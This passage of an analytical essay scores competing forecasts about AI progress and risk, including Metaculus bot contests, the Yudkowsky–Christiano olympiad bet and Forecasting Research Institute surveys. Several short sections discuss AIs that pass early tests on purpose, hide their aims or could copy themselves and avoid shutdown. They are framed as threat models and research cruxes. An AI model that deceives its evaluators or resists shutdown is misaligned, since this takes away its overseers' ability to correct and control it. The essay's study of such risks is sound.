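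Figures on adoption are more relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their prediction of "decades" can't be shown wrong for a long time. They could let other people score it sooner by naming a share of working hours that, if reached by 2030, would count against their view.

"AI as Normal Technology" presents the claim that AI is normal technology as a description, a prediction and a recommendation, which also makes the claim harder to test. The paper predicts that adoption will stay slow where mistakes are dangerous, but it also says that governments must regulate such uses. If hospitals adopted unreliable AI very quickly, the prediction would have failed, but a defender could blame governments instead.

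They also waver on whether evidence can settle the dispute. They say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, but later in the essay they write that their camp's differences with the AI safety camp are unlikely to be resolved empirically.

### The forecasting test

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions could soon be proved wrong. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast elections and other geopolitical events, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They therefore predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at such forecasting, particularly humans who work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. They set no deadline, and they admit that making the predictions precise takes some care, because it isn't clear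 how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

A rival forecast includes the missing details. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. They would count the prediction as correct if AI beat superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) who were working without AI, or if it got a better Brier score than well-regarded forecasting platforms on a representative set of questions.

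The forecasting site Metaculus has been running the most direct test, a contest between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
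| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and the best bot beat the other six. (There were 274 bots, so whichever came first probably had some luck.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, built by Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with predictions the superforecasters made in 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare forecasts made at different times on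 different questions, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable each year.

Market questions have another weakness as a test, because forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster on the benchmark had beaten that price after correcting for the 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but both could have achieved most of their performance by copying the price.

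Even so, AI forecasting has improved since 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters relied on questions with known answers, so information about the results could leak in. The newer contests use questions about the future. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He changed his mind in August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament that was still under way. He works with a company that makes one of the competing bots.

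By Ren and Khoja's deadline, AI had matched the best human forecasters but had not clearly passed them. Ren and Khoja had given that outcome a 40% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no number, but even if they had been certain of that outcome, it would favor their forecast by only 2.5 to 1, or 1.3 bits.

A bot that was going to surpass humans would also match them at some point. For this reason, Scott Alexander calls the prediction a great test case in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If AI reaches the level of the best humans and stops, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If it far surpasses them, people should worry that it will do the same in other skills. In July 2026, Alexander expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

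How decisive next summer's contest will be depends on the lead each side predicts. Wilson's figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points for the summer contest. Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor predict a tie next summer and a rival predicts that the bots will win by 10 points. If the standard error stays the same and the bots do win by 10, the result would favour the rival by about 130 to 1, or seven bits. A tie would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by as much. But if the rival predicts a win by only 5 points, a tie or a 5-point win would provide less than two bits of evidence. The two sides should therefore agree now on how large a lead is "meaningful".

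They should also agree on what help the human forecasters can have. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI for research. Ren and Khoja specified people working without it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind teams with simple tools. If bots beat unaided people but not those teams, both predictions could turn out right.

A clear win for the bots would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's account of human limits, but not Pope and Belrose's argument that even superhuman AI will stay controllable. Within the optimists' mixture, weight would shift from slow progress to fast but manageable progress. Several more years of ties would shift weight back toward slow progress.

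### What "found and fixed" rules out

Barnett and colleagues say that finding and fixing problems made models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect this to keep working because they think AIs will pass through a stage where they can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. They compare an AI at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which couldn't wipe out humanity.

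The record since GPT-1 is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-1 could only continue a piece of text, so much of the improvement has been in understanding instructions, which pessimists also expected. Measuring whether models stop when someone tells them to, or respect a limit that gets in the way of their task, would be more informative.

The forecast "problems will be found and fixed" is compatible with almost any pattern of incidents. An optimist could read few incidents as a sign that the fixes are working, many as a sign that developers are finding problems, and a fault that returns in model after model as one they haven't finished fixing. Even the trend is ambiguous without a measure of use, because if incidents tripled while use grew tenfold, the rate would fall by 70%. An optimist could make the claim definite by forecasting, for example, that a fault found in one model will be at most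 half as common in its successor, and saying how often this should hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor's model rules out a little more. They argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot asked to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory. This implies that mild failures should come before severe ones of the same kind.

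Optimists and pessimists could both make forecasts about the first AI accident to cost more than $1 billion. Suppose an optimist is 95% sure that somebody will already have reported a milder case of the same fault, and a pessimist, who expects AIs to hide their aims, puts this at 50%. If nobody had reported one, the accident would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1. If somebody had, it would favour the optimist by 1.9 to 1.

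The argument from early failures doesn't cover an AI that passes the early tests on purpose. For that case, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on developers' ability to detect deception, which they call an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to help. They don't say how much undetected deception would show that the engineering was failing.

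Narayanan and Kapoor's account of competition between companies also fits more than one outcome. They say the careful makers of self-driving cars did best. Waymo leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. In social media, however, competition pushed companies to neglect safety, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so either result would fit. But they also suggest that the result depends on how easily people can trace a harm to a product. They could use this to predict in which AI industries careless companies will do well.

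Barnett and colleagues say their argument would fail if AI's power jumped instantaneously. Narayanan and Kapoor say theirs would fail if there were an unusually intense arms race, or a company so large that its failure could bring down civilisation. Neither group names a rate or severity of incidents that would change their minds. Earlier warning signs would be more useful, because by the time anyone observed a jump in AI's power, it would be too late to do much about it.

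### Erdil's two numbers

Ege Erdil, one of Barnett's co-authors, gave dated probabilities in "AI researchers debate what we should do next", which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that produces AI better than any human expert, at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

Both forecasts are diffuse. If a rival gives the explosion 50%, Erdil will score 0.7 bits better than the rival if it doesn't happen and 1.3 bits worse if it does. If we know only the median of Erdil's distribution for the date of full automation, no single date would count heavily against it.

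The 20% is harder to reconcile with the essay Erdil wrote with Barnett and Besiroglu. An intelligence explosion, even if it weren't instantaneous, would shorten the stage in which developers are supposed to notice and fix problems. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% with gradual progress and 30% with an explosion, the overall risk is 6.8%, of which the explosion contributes 6 percentage points. Someone who accepts Erdil's 20% and wants a total near 1% has to argue that finding and fixing problems would work almost as well during an explosion.

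Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of sudden take-off, but they say their argument about slow economic effects would hold however fast AI methods improved. A sudden take-off in 2028 followed by decades of slow adoption would therefore be consistent with their main thesis, though it would severely test the method that Barnett and colleagues rely on for safety.

| | Speed and ability | Control | Final outcome |
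|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharp and tested** | LeCun's claim that a model trained on text could never learn that objects move with a table (failed) | None | None |
| **Sharp and untested** | Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on AI forecasting (AI level with professionals by summer 2026, with no agreed margin for a win) and on persuasion | None | Pope and Belrose's 1% for extinction |
| **Diffuse** | Erdil's 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 and median of 2040 for full automation | None | None |
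| **Not yet definite** | Narayanan and Kapoor's economic effects over decades; LeCun's argument that errors build up | Pope and Belrose's generations that control the next; Barnett and colleagues' finding and fixing of problems; Narayanan and Kapoor's view of deception as an engineering problem | None |

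## Forecasts on questions that both camps answered

Pessimists and optimists have rarely given probabilities for the same event in advance. The best-known attempt is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also takes the danger from AI seriously but expected a smoother path to powerful systems. In November 2021 they looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school pupils.

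Christiano set out both forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would be able to win a gold medal. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and didn't name a higher figure when Christiano invited him to, so Christiano said he would treat the forecast as exactly 16%. On these figures, a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or one bit, and four years without one would favour Christiano by 0.92/0.84, or about an eighth of a bit.

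In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano accepted that the answer was yes.

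Yudkowsky therefore gained one bit. Selective quotation could make it two, because Christiano had put the chance below 4% early in the 2021 conversation. He explained on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal cut-offs, and that 8% was the figure to use for the bet. Using 8% is fair because it was his last forecast before the result.

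Both men also gave much lower probabilities than some other people. A commenter under Christiano's post said they had bet the price on that market down from 58% to 40%. Anyone who stayed at 40% would have scored 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky and 2.3 bits better than Christiano.

### What the olympiad bit concerns

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in AI ability, from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. These changes multiply the odds by 2.3 and 2, so he regarded the medal as roughly one bit of evidence on each question. By conservation of expected evidence, four years without a medal should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

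He also listed the bet's limits. Automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result would be weak evidence about whether extrapolating trends works. Companies had invested little in the field, so the result would not show whether progress is smooth where many competitors are spending heavily. The bit is about the speed and smoothness of progress, and even there it mostly reflects two people's quick guesses about a field neither had worked in. One commenter thought observers should give Yudkowsky about 5% more weight relative to Christiano, not twice as much. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling the weight to a footnote.

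In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The medal therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers happened to choose, which is another reason for caution. Christiano had foreseen this kind of luck and had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Neither company's model solved it in 2025, but Yudkowsky had given no probability for that question, so the result gave Christiano no advantage over him.

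Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything else to bet on. Yudkowsky named several developments that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was hard to see how Yudkowsky could collect if he won. They found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time and in which Yudkowsky was the one calling something very unlikely.

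### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger comparison in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. They answered 172 questions, with horizons from a couple of years to the end of the century, and tried to persuade one another. The two groups disagreed widely about the largest risks, and the experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were.

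By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to four results in AI. Three are scores on the language-model tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The last column converts the probabilities to bits.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' lead |
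|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

The leads add up to six bits, or about 65 to 1. That is too generous to the experts, because all four results depended on how fast language models would improve. Counting the four as a single result would leave an average lead of 1.5 bits, and the right figure is probably somewhere in between. (These are also group figures, so they don't describe any one person's model.)

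Climate experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected companies to capture far more carbon from the air than they did, and the experts were further off. AI experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were more accurate.

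The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur.

It then divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the olympiad result cited by pessimists nor the superforecasters' general reputation cited by optimists shows that better forecasters favour one side. This is a fairly weak test, though, since most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and someone's record on hydrogen prices may have little to do with their judgement of AI.

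The next batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts gain 3.2 bits if he does, and the superforecasters gain about 0.1 if he doesn't.

### Forecasts since 2025

The institute now also surveys a standing panel every month, which it described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work on AI policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

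The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had been more bullish than most of the panel, and had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. He had also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

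In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath is a predicted score, so it can't be converted to bits without his probabilities for other scores. His forecast on famous open problems can be converted, because he gave a probability. He put a 7% chance on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven celebrated math problems with a million-dollar reward) by December 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. If that counts as a yes, Todd scored 2.8 bits worse than anyone who had said 50%.

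The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Scored the same way, that forecast loses only 0.7 bits, even though the solution came about 14 years before the deadline. The score for a yes-or-no question doesn't reflect how early the solution came, so it understates the panel's surprise.

Todd traces many of the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast trend continued. Since several of the misses come from this one wrong guess, his list of them is less damning than its length suggests. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which is slightly better news for optimists who expect slow adoption than for those who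 expected slow progress in the models themselves.

Some people with high estimates of the risk did better at forecasting AI's test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exact for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for a test of machine-learning research. The forecasts were too high for the coding test SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for a test of hacking skill. The respondents also expected AI companies' revenue to be about half of what it was.

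Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Together, those forecasts score 0.1 bits worse than answering 50% each time, because the loss on weapons slightly outweighed the gains on the other two. Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on the test-score questions, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Because the comparison groups people by when they expected human-level AI, it does not show whether the more worried respondents forecast better.

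### Faster progress and the two camps

All these underestimates count against models of slow progress, whichever camp held them, but they do not by themselves separate fast-progress optimists from pessimists.

The superforecasters came to expect faster AI progress than the experts did, but they remained more optimistic about its effects. In 2022 they had forecast slower progress than the experts on all four AI results. By spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected faster progress. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Yet 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

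Fast progress can still raise a person's overall estimate of the risk. The panel's survey of May and June 2026 asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Someone who used to expect slow progress and accepts those figures should be more worried now. But even with rapid progress, the median expert gives a 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens this century.

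The panel's next survey, in summer 2026, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the forecasts for a world of rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy, so rapid progress is part of the good scenarios as well as the bad ones.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

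In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find near-term questions that do bear on the risk. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger, and had them work together for eight weeks. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants, who were all domain experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

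The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The final odds still differ by a factor of about 200, or 7.7 bits, even though the concerned group's 20% is far below what Yudkowsky would say.

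Participants then proposed cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. For each one, they said how likely a yes was and what they would believe about catastrophe after either answer. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

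The institute gives an example of how informative a good question was for people in each group. A concerned person at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring result, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%; otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% sees a one-in-five chance of an alarming result, which would raise the estimate to 3.4%; otherwise it would fall to 0.4%. The reassuring result would be a substantial update for the concerned person (2.3 bits), as would the alarming result for the sceptic (1.8 bits). But the sceptic's estimate would rise by only 2.4 percentage points even though it more than triples, so nearly all of any narrowing has to come from the concerned side. Measuring the gap in percentage points therefore understates how much a sceptic can learn.

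Both sides can expect a question to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about what the answer will be. If they give it the same probability, then by conservation of expected evidence they should expect the gap to be just as wide, on average, after the answer. The institute similarly argues that if a single question could remove much of the disagreement, the groups would probably disagree less already.

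General progress in AI and its near-term economic effects turned out to be poor cruxes. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If that happens, it will favour the sceptics by 0.03 bits. The groups disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

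The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, because they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations would change their views. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as very low human well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

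Experts and superforecasters in the 2026 panel also gave similar forecasts for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If it happens, the superforecasters will score less than 0.2 bits better than the experts. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether such an event would lead to protective rules before anything worse could happen.

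That disagreement could become a forecast. Both groups already give a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. (In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released.) Pessimists and optimists could instead forecast whether a government will impose such a block within a year of the first major AI disaster. If optimists said 60% and pessimists 20%, a block would favour the optimists by 1.6 bits, and a year without one would favour the pessimists by one bit.
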